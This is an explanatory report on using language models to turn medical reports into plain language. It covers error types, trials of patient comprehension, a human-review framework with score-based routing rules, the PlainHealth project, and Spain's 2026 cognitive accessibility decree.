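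Hallucinations become rarer in better models, but the evidence does not show that they disappear. Ondov and colleagues saw large, convincing hallucinations even when a system had only one sentence to rewrite. They also report that older rule-based programs tended to keep the facts but break the grammar, whereas the typical language model error is a wrong fact in fluent text. Readers can take broken grammar as a sign that something may be wrong, but in a fluent rewrite the amoxicillin error looks just like a correct instruction. A reviewer who has read 200 good rewrites may stop checking the drug names.

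Model size matters less for oversimplification, because the right level of detail depends on what a particular patient needs. Llama 3.3 70B still left information out of 7% of reports, and the two models that Githinji and colleagues tested shortened their texts despite an instruction not to summarise. A prompt that lists what to keep, such as warning signs and follow-up dates, might help a small model more than adding parameters would.

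The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between models. Alabed and colleagues found an average accuracy rating of 4.77 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 4.09 for the older GPT-3.5, but the ratings came from different studies, with different reports and raters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so its good result in Bonn may be due more to better training than to more parameters. Mixtral did no better than Llama 3 70B despite having about twice as many parameters, though it uses only some of them for each token.

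A fairer test would compare models of different sizes from the same family on the same texts. The Madrid study includes two such pairs: Llama 1B and 3B, and Salamandra 2B and 7B. The announcement does not give error counts for these four models, which would show whether the larger model in each pair made fewer errors of each type.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4o and probably make fewer of these errors. But measuring rare errors requires a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 rewrites contains a dangerous error, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen rewrites and find no dangerous errors. That is 50 times as many as the Bonn radiologists checked for each model.

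Another option is to have a larger model check the small model's rewrites. The title of a paper by Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, gives a discouraging result for two older models working from a prompt alone. Those models had to find errors in the radiology reports themselves. Checking a rewrite against its original may be easier, because the original contains the correct drug and dose.

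## Testing whether patients understand more

UC3M presents the Madrid work as a way to help patients understand their health and follow their treatment, but it reports no test with patients in its announcement. The study's five measures cover the rewrites and the resources used to produce them, not whether patients benefit. Other researchers have begun to test that, mostly with larger models.

### Four outcomes

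The man with heart failure in the invented emergency report has to take furosemide, stop anti-inflammatory painkillers and have a blood test. A rewrite of his report could succeed in four ways, and each has to be tested separately.

| Outcome | In this man's case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Better readability score | The words and sentences are shorter | A formula, without any readers |
| Feeling of understanding | He says the report is clear | A rating scale |
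| Correct answers | Asked whether he can take ibuprofen, he says no | Questions with right and wrong answers, for readers who get the original or the rewrite at random |
| Correct action | He leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard and goes for the blood test | Follow-up at home, with pill counts, pharmacy records or attendance at appointments |

Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the next. The man may find every sentence clear without realising that ibuprofen is one of the banned painkillers. He may know this and take it anyway because his knee hurts. Or he may follow the instructions correctly without understanding any of them, because his daughter sorts his tablets.

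Most researchers have measured only readability scores and people's opinions of the rewrites. Alabed and colleagues combined 38 radiology studies, in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed the rewrites. The review's main outcomes were these people's ratings and the readability of the texts.

### How clear readers find the rewrites

*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's rewrites with doctors' for 64 German reports from a clinic in Ulm for older people at risk of falls. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, rewrote all 64 using a prompt with four examples. Two doctors rewrote 32 each.

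The raters did not know who had written each text. They were 64 lay people aged 65 to 91, a sports scientist who works in geriatric care, and a geriatrician. The lay people came from a community meeting centre, assisted living and the clinic, and they rated reports about other people. Scores could range from 4 to 20.

| Raters | Doctors' versions | Model's versions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 older lay people | 14.95 | 17.27 |
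| Sports scientist | 16.77 | 17.89 |
| Geriatrician | 14.52 | 13.92 |

The geriatrician's small preference for the doctors' versions could be due to chance. The other two differences are too large for that.

The lay people rated the clarity of the text, its language, and how suitable and positive its content was. Only the two experts rated completeness, and both found the doctors' versions more complete. The doctors' versions were also much longer, averaging 2,510 characters compared with 1,523 for the AI versions, partly because the prompt asked for brevity while the doctors had no length limit.

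In 48 cases, at least one expert rated the model's version as less complete. Two researchers, one of whom had written half of the doctors' versions, searched these cases for omissions that would directly affect treatment. They found three: a recommended MRI scan and two referrals to hospital. High ratings from lay readers therefore don't rule out oversimplification.

Other studies of ratings also favour AI rewrites. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 314 patients compared simplifications by ChatGPT and by radiologists, and preferred ChatGPT's in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* reports large gains in clarity, trust and usability over an original report, but also notes that the original was meant for doctors, which makes the size of the gains less impressive.

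The Munich study that found omissions in 7% of Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites was also a trial with patients. According to The ASCO Post, the researchers assigned 200 cancer patients alternately to a standard CT report or a simplified one that a radiologist had reviewed. AuntMinnie reports that the patients rated their own comprehension on a seven-point scale, so even this trial measured only how well they felt they understood the reports.

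Doctors' ratings can't replace patients' ratings. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, three orthopaedic surgeons gave the rewrites a median of 5 out of 5 for understandability, but only 47% of 100 volunteers agreed that they understood the terms.

### What readers get right

Researchers who asked questions with right and wrong answers also found gains, but of very different sizes. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), patients of Duke University's health system in the United States each read four discharge notes about other people, two originals and two rewritten by GPT-4, assigned at random. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write a detailed summary for a patient with low health literacy, according to slides from Duke's clinical research institute (DCRI, 2025).

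2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* reports that the simplified notes raised scores on four multiple-choice questions by 1.2 points. Black and Hispanic patients gained more than others, as did patients who reported less health knowledge. However, only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree, so the study lost many of the people who seem to benefit most.

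Three further studies used different texts and readers:

- Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, wrote a realistic Italian discharge letter and had GPT-4 rewrite it. They tested one pair of letters on adults recruited through social media and a longer pair on medical and nursing students in Turin. People whose age was an even number got one version and the rest got the other.
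- In the randomised trial in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026), people recruited online read either a brain scan report or an AI version of it.
- Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, gave German patient actors both versions of a discharge letter, in random order. The actors, who are trained to play patients for medical students, had to name the points that mattered for their safety.

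| Study | Readers | Measure | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert and colleagues, general public | 341 | Median score out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bert and colleagues, students | 791 | Median score out of 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Brain MRI trial | 803 | Average score out of 7 | 5.61 | 5.78 |
| Holderried and colleagues | 48 | Safety points fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |

The Turin study of the general public found the largest gain in understanding, even though the rewrite scored slightly worse for readability. On Gulpease, an Italian formula on which higher means easier, the original letter scored 49.9 and the rewrite 48.6. The prompt had asked GPT-4 for clearer organisation and explicit explanations as well as simpler language, and readability formulas don't measure organisation or explanations.

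About a quarter of the participants in that study did not finish the comprehension questions. Bert and colleagues found that the rewrite's lead of 1.52 points would disappear only if every missing reader of the rewrite scored 0 and every missing reader of the original scored 5. A bigger limitation is that the study used only one letter, which the researchers wrote themselves. If they made it harder to understand than a typical letter, the measured gain would be larger than patients could expect.

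The one thing the rewrites did not help readers do, in either Turin study, was identify the date of the follow-up appointment. Yet in the public study, readers of the rewrite agreed much more strongly that they could follow the instructions without further explanation (a median of 4 out of 5, against 2), so patients can feel confident about their instructions and still get the appointment date wrong.

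The brain MRI trial found almost no gain in understanding. More than 80% of its participants had a university degree, and those who read the original report already got 80% of the answers right, which left little room for improvement. The paper reports p = 0.007 from a test that compares ranks, but comparing the two averages directly gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a plausible range from no gain to about a third of a question.

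In the study by Holderried and colleagues, the benefit depended on the kind of information. The share of medication points that the actors stated fully rose from 50.8% with the original to 66.9% with the rewrite. Their results also improved for appointments and other practical arrangements, but only modestly for preventing complications and hardly at all for lifestyle advice. They still missed 24.3% of the points altogether with the rewrite, compared with 34.8% with the original.

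### Eight hundred patients, and who understood best

The largest study with patients is *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. Researchers first had three models simplify 320 radiology reports. All three made the reports significantly more readable, and DeepSeek-R1 possibly did best. The researchers then tested simplified reports with 800 patients in a clinical setting. The patients' comprehension improved, both by their own account and on objective measures, and their anxiety about their health fell.

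The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not quote the questions. It reports only that the improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.05), but with 800 patients even a small improvement can be significant. If the researchers compared two groups of 400, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations would have been enough, and the brain MRI trial shows that a difference of about that size can mean little. The abstract also mentions inconsistent output and missing anatomical details, and it recommends the models as an aid for radiologists rather than a replacement.

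The evidence on anxiety is mixed. In the brain MRI trial, the two groups were equally anxious, and people who understood more were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey of 1,815 people whose anxiety fell after they read AI versions of lung screening reports. But they had all read the original first, so some of the relief may have come from reading the same findings twice. The content of the report probably matters too, since a clear explanation is more likely to reassure someone with a harmless spot on the lung than someone with a tumour.

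Patients with more education understood the reports better in the *npj* study. Among patients with the same level of education, older ones understood them better, perhaps because they had more practice reading medical reports. The abstract does not give the size of either difference.

The shoulder MRI study found the opposite for age: older volunteers were less likely to say that they understood the terms (a correlation of −0.35). Both results can be true. One reason is that the volunteers rated themselves. Another is that older people have on average spent fewer years in school, so age and education are easy to confuse. These invented percentages of readers who understand a report show how:

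| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 70% | 80% |
| Without a degree | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone, if 70% of younger and 20% of older people have a degree | 61% | 56% |

Older readers do better than younger readers with the same level of education, but worse overall. A hospital that tested a rewrite only on average patients could therefore misjudge who needs help.

### Older adults and people with intellectual disabilities

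An earlier study by the Madrid group, which Moreno and Martínez summarise, also provides evidence that readers differ. In it, 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged whether proposed synonyms could replace difficult words in a text.

| Synonyms accepted | Older adults | People with intellectual disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 7.6% |
| Some | 58.9% | 67.5% |
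| All | 24.5% | 24.9% |

The older adults rejected every proposal more than twice as often. They also marked more words as difficult in a separate task, so they were not rejecting synonyms because they found the original words easy. Participants with primary schooling or none accepted synonyms correctly in about 78–80% of cases, compared with about 65% for those with secondary education.

Asking people whether they accept a synonym doesn't test whether they understand it. A retired teacher may understand a sentence perfectly with "swelling" in place of *edema*, but reject the word because it seems imprecise. Someone with an intellectual disability may accept a synonym to please the interviewer, a common problem in research that relies on yes-or-no questions. The study shows that the two groups judge the same words differently, but not which group would have learned more from the simplified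 text. With 25 people in each group, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

MEDICLARO's three experts have worked particularly with people with intellectual disabilities, while many of the patients who receive long reports are elderly. A word that works well for one group may annoy or confuse the other, so it matters which group the test readers come from.

### A summary for each reader

If readers differ, a model could write a different text for each one. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people in the United States who had no medical training. The texts were summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a treatment, rather than patients' own reports.

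Each participant read plain-language summaries of three reviews, written by experts. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then received a new summary based on those questions. After each summary, they answered questions by selecting all the correct statements.

The average score was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. Eight of those 13 lost a single point. In some of the other five cases, the conversation had led to speculation or drawn attention away from the main findings.

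Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. But no correlation between their ratings and their scores was stronger than 0.08. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest link. Even so, the result is a reason not to use satisfaction surveys as evidence that patients understand their reports.

The design cannot show that personalisation caused the gain. People who question a chatbot about a text spend more time thinking about it, and they might have done just as well if they had then read the experts' summary. The personalised summaries also differed in length and style. Everyone had the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped, although the researchers found no clear sign of steady learning. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, only 50 stayed to the end.

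Chan and colleagues then measured the risks in a separate experiment. They gave five models information about each reader, either as a list of characteristics or as a first-person life story. One of the models, Qwen3 4B, is close in size to those in the Madrid study.

| | No personal information | List | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: statements supported by the source | 97.6% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
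| Qwen3 4B: statements supported by the source | 91.9% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2: summaries that reinforced a bias | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B: summaries that reinforced a bias | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |

Reinforcing a bias here means adding or strengthening a prejudiced description of a protected group, such as people of a certain age or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 checked all the models, including itself, though medical annotators had tested its judgement on a sample.

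Personalisation also made the added explanations less reliable. The researchers could verify 64% of GPT-5.2's explanations without personalisation, 51% with the list and 49% with the life story. Some of the unverified explanations may be true, because the check used only five excerpts from medical papers. A hospital could not solve the problem by forbidding explanations, because patients need some additions, such as the mention of ibuprofen in the heart failure report.

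The smaller model was less accurate to begin with, and its accuracy fell further. A hospital using a small model would therefore do better to let patients choose between two or three versions that someone has checked than to generate a new one for each patient.

### From answers to action

Of these trials, a German one with hospital inpatients comes closest to measuring action. Rust, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation*, randomly assigned 128 people in Wuppertal to receive either a standard discharge summary or a version written by GPT-4o and reviewed by the treating doctor. Unlike the readers in most of the other trials, these patients received documents about their own illness.

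The researchers measured "patient activation", meaning a person's knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after their own health. Patients with the GPT-4o version scored 9.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1). That is a substantial gain, and earlier research links higher activation to fewer problems after discharge. But patients rated themselves in a questionnaire at discharge, before taking any tablets at home, so even those who felt confident may later have taken the wrong dose.

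In the lung screening survey, people said after reading the AI version that they would be more willing to wait for their appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day, but they were responding to an imagined situation. Reimann and colleagues plan a trial whose main outcome is adherence, meaning whether patients follow the advice they get. They will have to separate the effect of the text from other reasons people don't follow advice, such as cost, side effects and forgetfulness.

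### A trial of the Madrid rewrites

Testing whether patients answer questions correctly would be much easier, and the Madrid group has used such methods before. Moreno and Martínez report that, in earlier work on a reading tool with definitions, synonyms and pictograms, the group gave comprehension questionnaires to older adults and people with intellectual disabilities and timed how long they took to find information.

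A trial could start with about a dozen real Spanish discharge reports, with the names removed. Each would have three versions: the original, a small model's rewrite and an expert's rewrite. Without the expert's version, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the model's rewriting or whether plain language alone was not enough. If the hospital plans to have clinicians correct the model's rewrites, the trial should also include the corrected versions.

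Recruiters should choose patients in waiting rooms rather than volunteers on the internet, and should include people over 75 and people who left school early. A computer would assign each person at random to one version of one report, which avoids the carry-over that was possible in the test by Estopà and colleagues. Readers should keep the text while they answer, because patients also have it at home.

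Clinicians would write the questions from the original report before anyone saw the rewrites. Otherwise they might ask only about what the model had kept. For the heart failure report, they could ask:

- How many furosemide tablets do you take, and at what time of day?
- You have a headache and there is ibuprofen at home. What do you do?
- When is your next blood test, and who arranges it?

People would answer in their own words because multiple-choice options can give the answer away. Markers who did not know which version a person had read would score each answer as right, wrong or "don't know". Wrong answers need to be counted separately because they are worse than "don't know", as in the scoring by Estopà and colleagues.

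The Turin researchers' assumptions give an idea of the size. They took a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point score and wanted to detect a difference of half a point. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 141 people

They aimed for 150 participants per group. If a quarter failed to finish, as in Turin, a trial with three groups would have to recruit about 600 people, and somewhat more to allow for differences between the dozen reports.

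Measuring a drop in dangerous misunderstandings requires a larger trial because they are rarer. If 10% of people misread a dose in the original report and 5% misread it in the rewrite, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

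## Using such a tool: human review and Spanish law

A hospital that adopts a rewriting tool has to stop faulty rewrites before they reach patients. In UC3M's announcement, Martínez says the models need human supervision, especially in healthcare, because all four model families made errors. In their 2026 paper, Moreno and Martínez proposed a framework for this supervision. People guide the model while it writes and check its output afterwards, and automatic scores help decide which texts an expert should see. The framework is for accessible texts in general. The paper illustrates it with a sentence about hunting and fishing licences and does not test it on medical reports.

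From 2 January 2027, Spanish health centres will also have to follow a decree that lets patients ask for information in a form they can understand.

### One rewrite from start to finish

Suppose a small model rewrites the invented report on the man with heart failure like this:

> You have heart failure, and it has got worse. Your heart is not pumping blood as well as it should. That is why you are short of breath and your legs are swollen.
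>
> Take one 40 mg furosemide tablet every morning. Stop taking anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Have a blood test with your family doctor.

The text is easy to read, and the mention of ibuprofen is useful. But the doctor wanted the blood test in seven days, and the rewrite leaves that out. Under the framework, the text would go through five stages:

1. The model generates the rewrite from a prompt that asks for short, active sentences and expanded abbreviations, with every fact and number intact. A person can accept or reject individual word choices at this stage.
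2. Software scores the rewrite. In this invented case, its readability is 84, its BERTScore 0.81 and its AlignScore 0.88.
3. The software applies a set of rules to the scores. If a rule's conditions hold, the rewrite goes to an expert.
4. The expert works through a checklist and can edit the text, approve it or ask for a new version. Here the expert adds "in seven days".
5. The patient receives the approved text, perhaps with a glossary or pictograms.

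The system also keeps the expert's correction. If reviewers often add missing dates, the developers can change the prompt or use the corrections to tune the model. The system records the prompt version, the scores and each decision, so an auditor can find out why a text with a wrong dose reached a patient.

### Two rules and their gaps

Moreno and Martínez offer these two rules as illustrations:

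- Send the text to an expert if its readability is above 80 and its BERTScore is below 0.85.
- Send it to an expert if its deletion score is above 0.40 and its AlignScore is below 0.80.

The first rule flags texts that are very easy to read but may have lost some meaning. The heart failure rewrite meets both conditions, so an expert reviews it. The second rule is meant to flag rewrites that cut essential content, but it does not catch the missing date because the AlignScore of 0.88 is above the limit.

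Other scores would seldom change this, because AlignScore does not penalise omissions and the rule sends a text to the experts only when both conditions are met. Requiring only one condition would catch more omissions but would also send the experts many harmless texts.

Moreno and Martínez label the deletion-score rule "excessive deletion of essentials", but a high SARI deletion score is good, because it means the model's deletions match an expert's. SARI also requires a reference version, which a new emergency department report won't have. A hospital could instead measure the share of the original's words that the model removed, but this is only a rough guide, because a good rewrite of "Dx: IC descompensada" replaces every word.

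Without a reference version, the software also has to calculate BERTScore against the original report. Ayesh and colleagues scored experts' rewrites of municipal news this way, and the average was only 0.75. If a hospital's scores were similar, the first rule would send most very readable rewrites to an expert, including excellent ones. It would also miss some bad rewrites. For example, a text with a readability of 78 and a BERTScore of 0.50 would pass because its readability is too low to trigger the rule.

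The limits are only examples, and Moreno and Martínez expect users to adjust them for each type of text and reader. A hospital could have clinicians mark a few hundred rewrites as safe or dangerous, then choose limits that catch nearly all the dangerous ones. But no limit helps with an error that barely changes the score, such as writing 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

A direct check is better for such errors. Software can list the drugs, doses and dates in the original and look for each of them in the rewrite. This would catch the missing seven days and the substitution of amoxicillin for levofloxacin. The framework allows extra rules of this kind, such as one triggered by a missing mandatory section. A reviewer would still have to catch errors of meaning, such as a warning about breathlessness that the rewrite links to the X-ray.

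### Why a good average can hide a bad rewrite

The framework also combines three qualities into a single index:

0.4 × readability + 0.3 × fidelity to the meaning + 0.3 × clear structure

These invented scores for two texts show the weakness of such an index:

| Invented scores | Readability | Fidelity | Structure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful text | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.788 |
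| Less faithful text | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.800 |

The more faithful text scores 0.332 + 0.246 + 0.210 = 0.788, and the less faithful one scores 0.380 + 0.150 + 0.270 = 0.800, so any pass mark that accepts the first text also accepts the second. A text with perfect readability and structure scores 0.70 even if its fidelity is zero.

If fidelity counted for 60% and the other two scores for 20% each, the more faithful of these two texts would lead by 0.798 to 0.670. But changing the weights won't reveal a single wrong dose if averaging has already hidden it in the fidelity score.

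The hospital therefore needs rules that apply whatever the index is. For example, a minimum fidelity of 0.75 would stop the second text and pass the first. The framework's first rule is stricter. If fidelity is the BERTScore and readability is the usual score divided by 100, the rule sends both texts to an expert, because a readability score of 83 is above 80 and a BERTScore of 0.82 is below 0.85. This is safe, but it takes the expert's time.

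Moreno and Martínez describe the weights as a starting point for deciding where a text goes next, and they want the pass mark to reflect how well readers understand the texts. Their checklist has a similar weakness. It covers six areas: words, sentences, structure, relevance, supports such as pictograms, and the adaptation of the prompt or model. A text complies if it satisfies two-thirds of them, or four. The item on preserving essential content falls under relevance, so a rewrite could omit the follow-up test and still comply. That item should be compulsory for medical reports.

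### Reports that always need an expert

Some of the framework's safeguards do not depend on scores. Experts check 5–10% of the outputs even when the system can approve texts automatically. They must also check outputs after any change of model or policy. The system must not automatically approve high-risk content; Moreno and Martínez give the example of drug doses in a discharge report.

That ban matters more than the rules because discharge reports usually list the patient's medication, so a hospital that followed the framework would have an expert check nearly all of them. The expert could still use the scores to decide where to look first. The hospital could automatically approve only texts such as directions to a clinic.

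Sampling alone would not protect patients. Suppose a hospital automatically releases 2,000 rewrites a month and 20 of them (1%) contain a dangerous error. On average, a 5% sample would catch one and a 10% sample would catch two. The other 18 or 19 would reach patients. With the 5% sample, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the experts would see none of the 20 and conclude that there were no dangerous errors. Sampling is useful for noticing that a system has become much worse, for example after an update.

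A hospital could reduce the review work by keeping the doses away from the model. A program would copy them from the prescription into a table, using wording that a pharmacist would need to approve only once. The model would then rewrite only the diagnosis and the explanations, and the reviewer would check that the rewritten text did not contradict the table.

### Who should review, and how long it takes

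In the paper's example about hunting licences, a model replaces *trámites* ("administrative procedures") with *papeleos*, a colloquial word for paperwork. A language specialist can decide, as the reviewer does here, to change it to *trámites administrativos*, which is clear without being too casual.

According to HULAT, someone has to check that a simplified text keeps the meaning, omits nothing relevant, contains nothing invented, treats sensitive terms properly and suits its reader. For a medical report, the first three checks require clinical knowledge and the original document. The treating doctor is the best person to do them and can also add missing information, such as who arranges the blood test. In the Wuppertal trial, the treating doctor reviewed each summary.

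The shoulder MRI study showed that doctors are less good at judging whether a text is clear. Language specialists and patients should therefore help judge clarity, but they cannot meet to review every discharge report. Their time is better spent reviewing the parts the hospital reuses, such as the prompt, the headings and the standard explanations of common drugs.

A Madrid hospital has already worked this way on documents written without AI. The Comunidad de Madrid (2025), the regional government, announced that patients, clinicians and communication staff at the Gregorio Marañón hospital had redesigned its appointment sheets, consent forms and instructions for preparing for a colonoscopy. A single check of a form by such a group can benefit thousands of patients.

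Moreno and Martínez do not give review times, so the figures in this estimate are invented. If a doctor reads a 400-word original and a 300-word rewrite at 200 words a minute, the review takes three and a half minutes. If one rewrite in five needs another five minutes of correction, the average rises to four and a half minutes.

Whether this saves time depends on what the hospital did before. If someone used to spend 20 minutes writing each patient's version by hand, the tool saves more than 15 minutes per report. But if patients used to get only the clinical report, reviewing 2,000 reports a month adds 150 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. The hospital may recover some of that time if fewer patients call with questions or return because they took the wrong tablet, but it would have to measure this.

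The hospital should also measure how many errors the reviewers find. One way is to plant known errors, such as a wrong antibiotic, in some of the rewrites and remove them before release. If reviewers miss a third of the planted errors, they are probably missing many real ones too. The hospital could then give them fewer reports per hour or have the software highlight every drug and number.

### PlainHealth

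The Madrid group is developing a set of tools called PlainHealth that would put some of these ideas into practice. Moreno leads the project and presented it at a workshop in Naples on 9 October 2026. According to HULAT, the suite is meant to transcribe speech, write reports for different recipients, put them into plain language, and add visual explanations and voice support. It includes quality checks, a record of how each text was produced, and human review. The workshop poster showed the planned architecture and one example of clinical information turned into a plain-language explanation and a visual care guide.

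Spain's State Research Agency is funding the project with €163,350, according to HULAT's *PlainHealth (Regulated Accessible Technology for Easier Communication and Interaction in Healthcare)*. The partners are Fundación Hospitalarias, the software company ADD Informática and the Spanish Red Cross. PlainHealth grew out of ACCESS2MEET, a videoconferencing platform the group completed in March 2025 for people with intellectual or sensory disabilities and older people with comprehension difficulties.

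The researchers plan to test the suite in four settings, which HULAT's *PlainHealth project accepted for funding in "Proyectos Prueba de Concepto 2025"* describes:

- In remote consultations, it provides subtitles and an accessible chat, then produces one report for clinicians and another for the patient.
- In face-to-face consultations, the doctor dictates, and the suite produces the official clinical note and a plain-language summary.
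- In residential care, it helps residents, relatives and staff communicate.
- For people who have trouble reading or using ordinary digital tools, it offers voice assistants.

Producing the clinical note and the patient's summary from the consultation has an advantage over rewriting a finished report. The summary could include details the doctor says aloud but leaves out of the note, such as who will book the blood test. The doctor could also correct the summary while the patient is still in the room.

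But speech recognition adds another source of error. *Sesenta* (60) and *setenta* (70) sound alike in Spanish. If a doctor dictates 60 mg of a drug and the software writes 70 mg, the clinical note is wrong and the patient's summary repeats the mistake. A factual consistency score would not reveal the mistake, because it compares the summary with the note, and the two agree. The doctor has to check the note before checking the summary.

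The visual guides also need checking, and text scores do not cover them. Blessing Jerry, Moreno and Martínez address a related problem in a paper on AI-generated accessible interfaces. According to HULAT's summary, their system builds interfaces from validated templates and alerts a human reviewer when automatic evaluation flags a possible problem. A care guide template could include a standard picture for "one tablet in the morning" so that the model does not have to draw a new one each time.

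PlainHealth is still under development. Its planned tests will matter more than its list of features, especially if the researchers record errors, review times and what patients understand.

### Whom the decree binds

Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published *Real Decreto 707/2026* (2026) on 3 September. The decree implements a 2022 law and sets minimum conditions for cognitive accessibility throughout the country. Regional governments, which run most of Spain's public healthcare, can set stricter conditions.

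The cognitive accessibility regulation binds public administrations and providers of goods and services, according to Discapnet's *El Gobierno aprueba el reglamento de accesibilidad cognitiva* (2026). The rules for health centres, in Article 9, are not limited to public ones and also cover veterinary clinics.

The decree is meant for everyone, but especially for people with cognitive difficulties. It defines these broadly, to include difficulties that result from disability, illness, age, poverty, illiteracy or not knowing the language. An older man who left school early and cannot follow his discharge report could therefore be among the people it is especially meant to help.

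### What patients can ask for

Under article 9, people who attend a health centre can ask for information in an accessible or adapted format and choose the type of adaptation. This includes information about medication and about possible treatments and procedures. They do not need a disability certificate, which the decree does require for some adaptations in employment and administrative procedures.

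Patients can also bring someone they trust to any consultation, examination or treatment. Emergency departments have to let people use their usual means of communication, such as a pictogram board.

Accessible information must be free, even if the provider uses an app or a virtual assistant to produce it. Requesting it must not cause undue delay, particularly in urgent cases. A hospital that has every rewrite checked therefore needs enough reviewers to deliver each one while the patient can still use it.

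The decree distinguishes three kinds of accessible language. For plain language (*lenguaje claro*), it recommends the Spanish edition of ISO 24495-1, the standard MEDICLARO is based on. For easy-to-read language (*lectura fácil*), it recommends UNE 153101. Simple language (*lenguaje sencillo*) can be spoken or written, uses short sentences and common words, and replaces abbreviations. Information has to be at least in simple language where the decree requires neither of the other two.

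Patients choose the type of adaptation, so a plain-language tool can meet only some requests. Someone with an intellectual disability may ask for an easy-to-read version, and another patient may want audio or pictograms.

### Whether it covers a patient's own report

None of the articles mentions individual medical reports, though the preamble gives a medical diagnosis as an example of something that people with cognitive difficulties may find impossible to understand. Article 9 provides a stronger argument that the law covers these reports, because it lets patients ask for adapted information on treatment and medication, and a discharge report contains much of that information. On that reading, the man with heart failure could ask for an accessible version of his instructions on furosemide and painkillers.

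It is less clear whether he could demand a rewrite of the whole report, including the test results. A hospital might argue that a spoken explanation or a separate sheet is enough. Article 9 also refers to services on the premises of health centres, so it may not cover a report that a patient opens on a website at home.

Some passages support a broader duty that would apply even without a request. One sets simple language as a general minimum. Another requires it for consent and instructions for use, although that passage concerns goods and services in general. But the article on the courts explicitly requires all judicial decisions and communications to be in an understandable format, and the government wrote no equivalent sentence for medical reports. The most natural reading is that hospitals must adapt information on treatment when patients ask, but need not produce a plain-language version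 of every report.

The government's own summary, *El Gobierno aprueba un decreto para garantizar la accesibilidad*, sounds broader. In it, the Ministerio de Derechos Sociales describes a duty to make all information easy to understand and to offer it in accessible formats without extra cost or delay. The ministry responsible for disability can issue more detailed rules, which could settle the question for medical reports.

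How much a hospital needs AI depends on how many adapted reports it must provide. If 20 patients a month ask for one, staff can write them by hand. If every patient is entitled to one, the hospital will hardly manage without automation.

The decree gives public bodies no extra money or staff, and they have to pay for the measures out of existing budgets. In the invented example, staff would have to take the 150 hours of review a month out of time for other work. Public administrations may offer grants to those who have to comply, but are not required to.

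The decree does not set its own fines. If a breach is also an offence under Spain's general disability law or a regional law, the penalties in that law apply.

### What it requires of AI

The decree contains very little about AI. The preamble lists it among the technologies that can make information accessible, and article 10 lets public administrations use it to guide people through procedures. No article requires anyone to check what an AI system writes, so the expert review that Moreno and Martínez propose goes beyond what the decree requires.

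The closest thing to a duty to check is the principle of validation. Where possible, specialised teams that include people with cognitive difficulties should verify and monitor how the accessibility measures work. A hospital could have such a team test a rewriting tool's prompts and a selection of its texts. The team would find confusing explanations, but it would not notice a wrong dose unless it included a clinician with access to the original reports.

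Other laws still apply alongside the decree, which specifically mentions data protection law. Measures that involve personal data must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Spain's Organic Law 3/2018. Rewriting a named patient's report involves such data, even if the model runs on the hospital's own computer.

A log kept for review may show why an expert changed a dose, but also who takes the drug and for what illness. Moreno and Martínez would limit what the logs contain and who can open them. The hospital must also consider data protection before it uses the experts' corrections to tune a model, because each correction comes from a patient's report.
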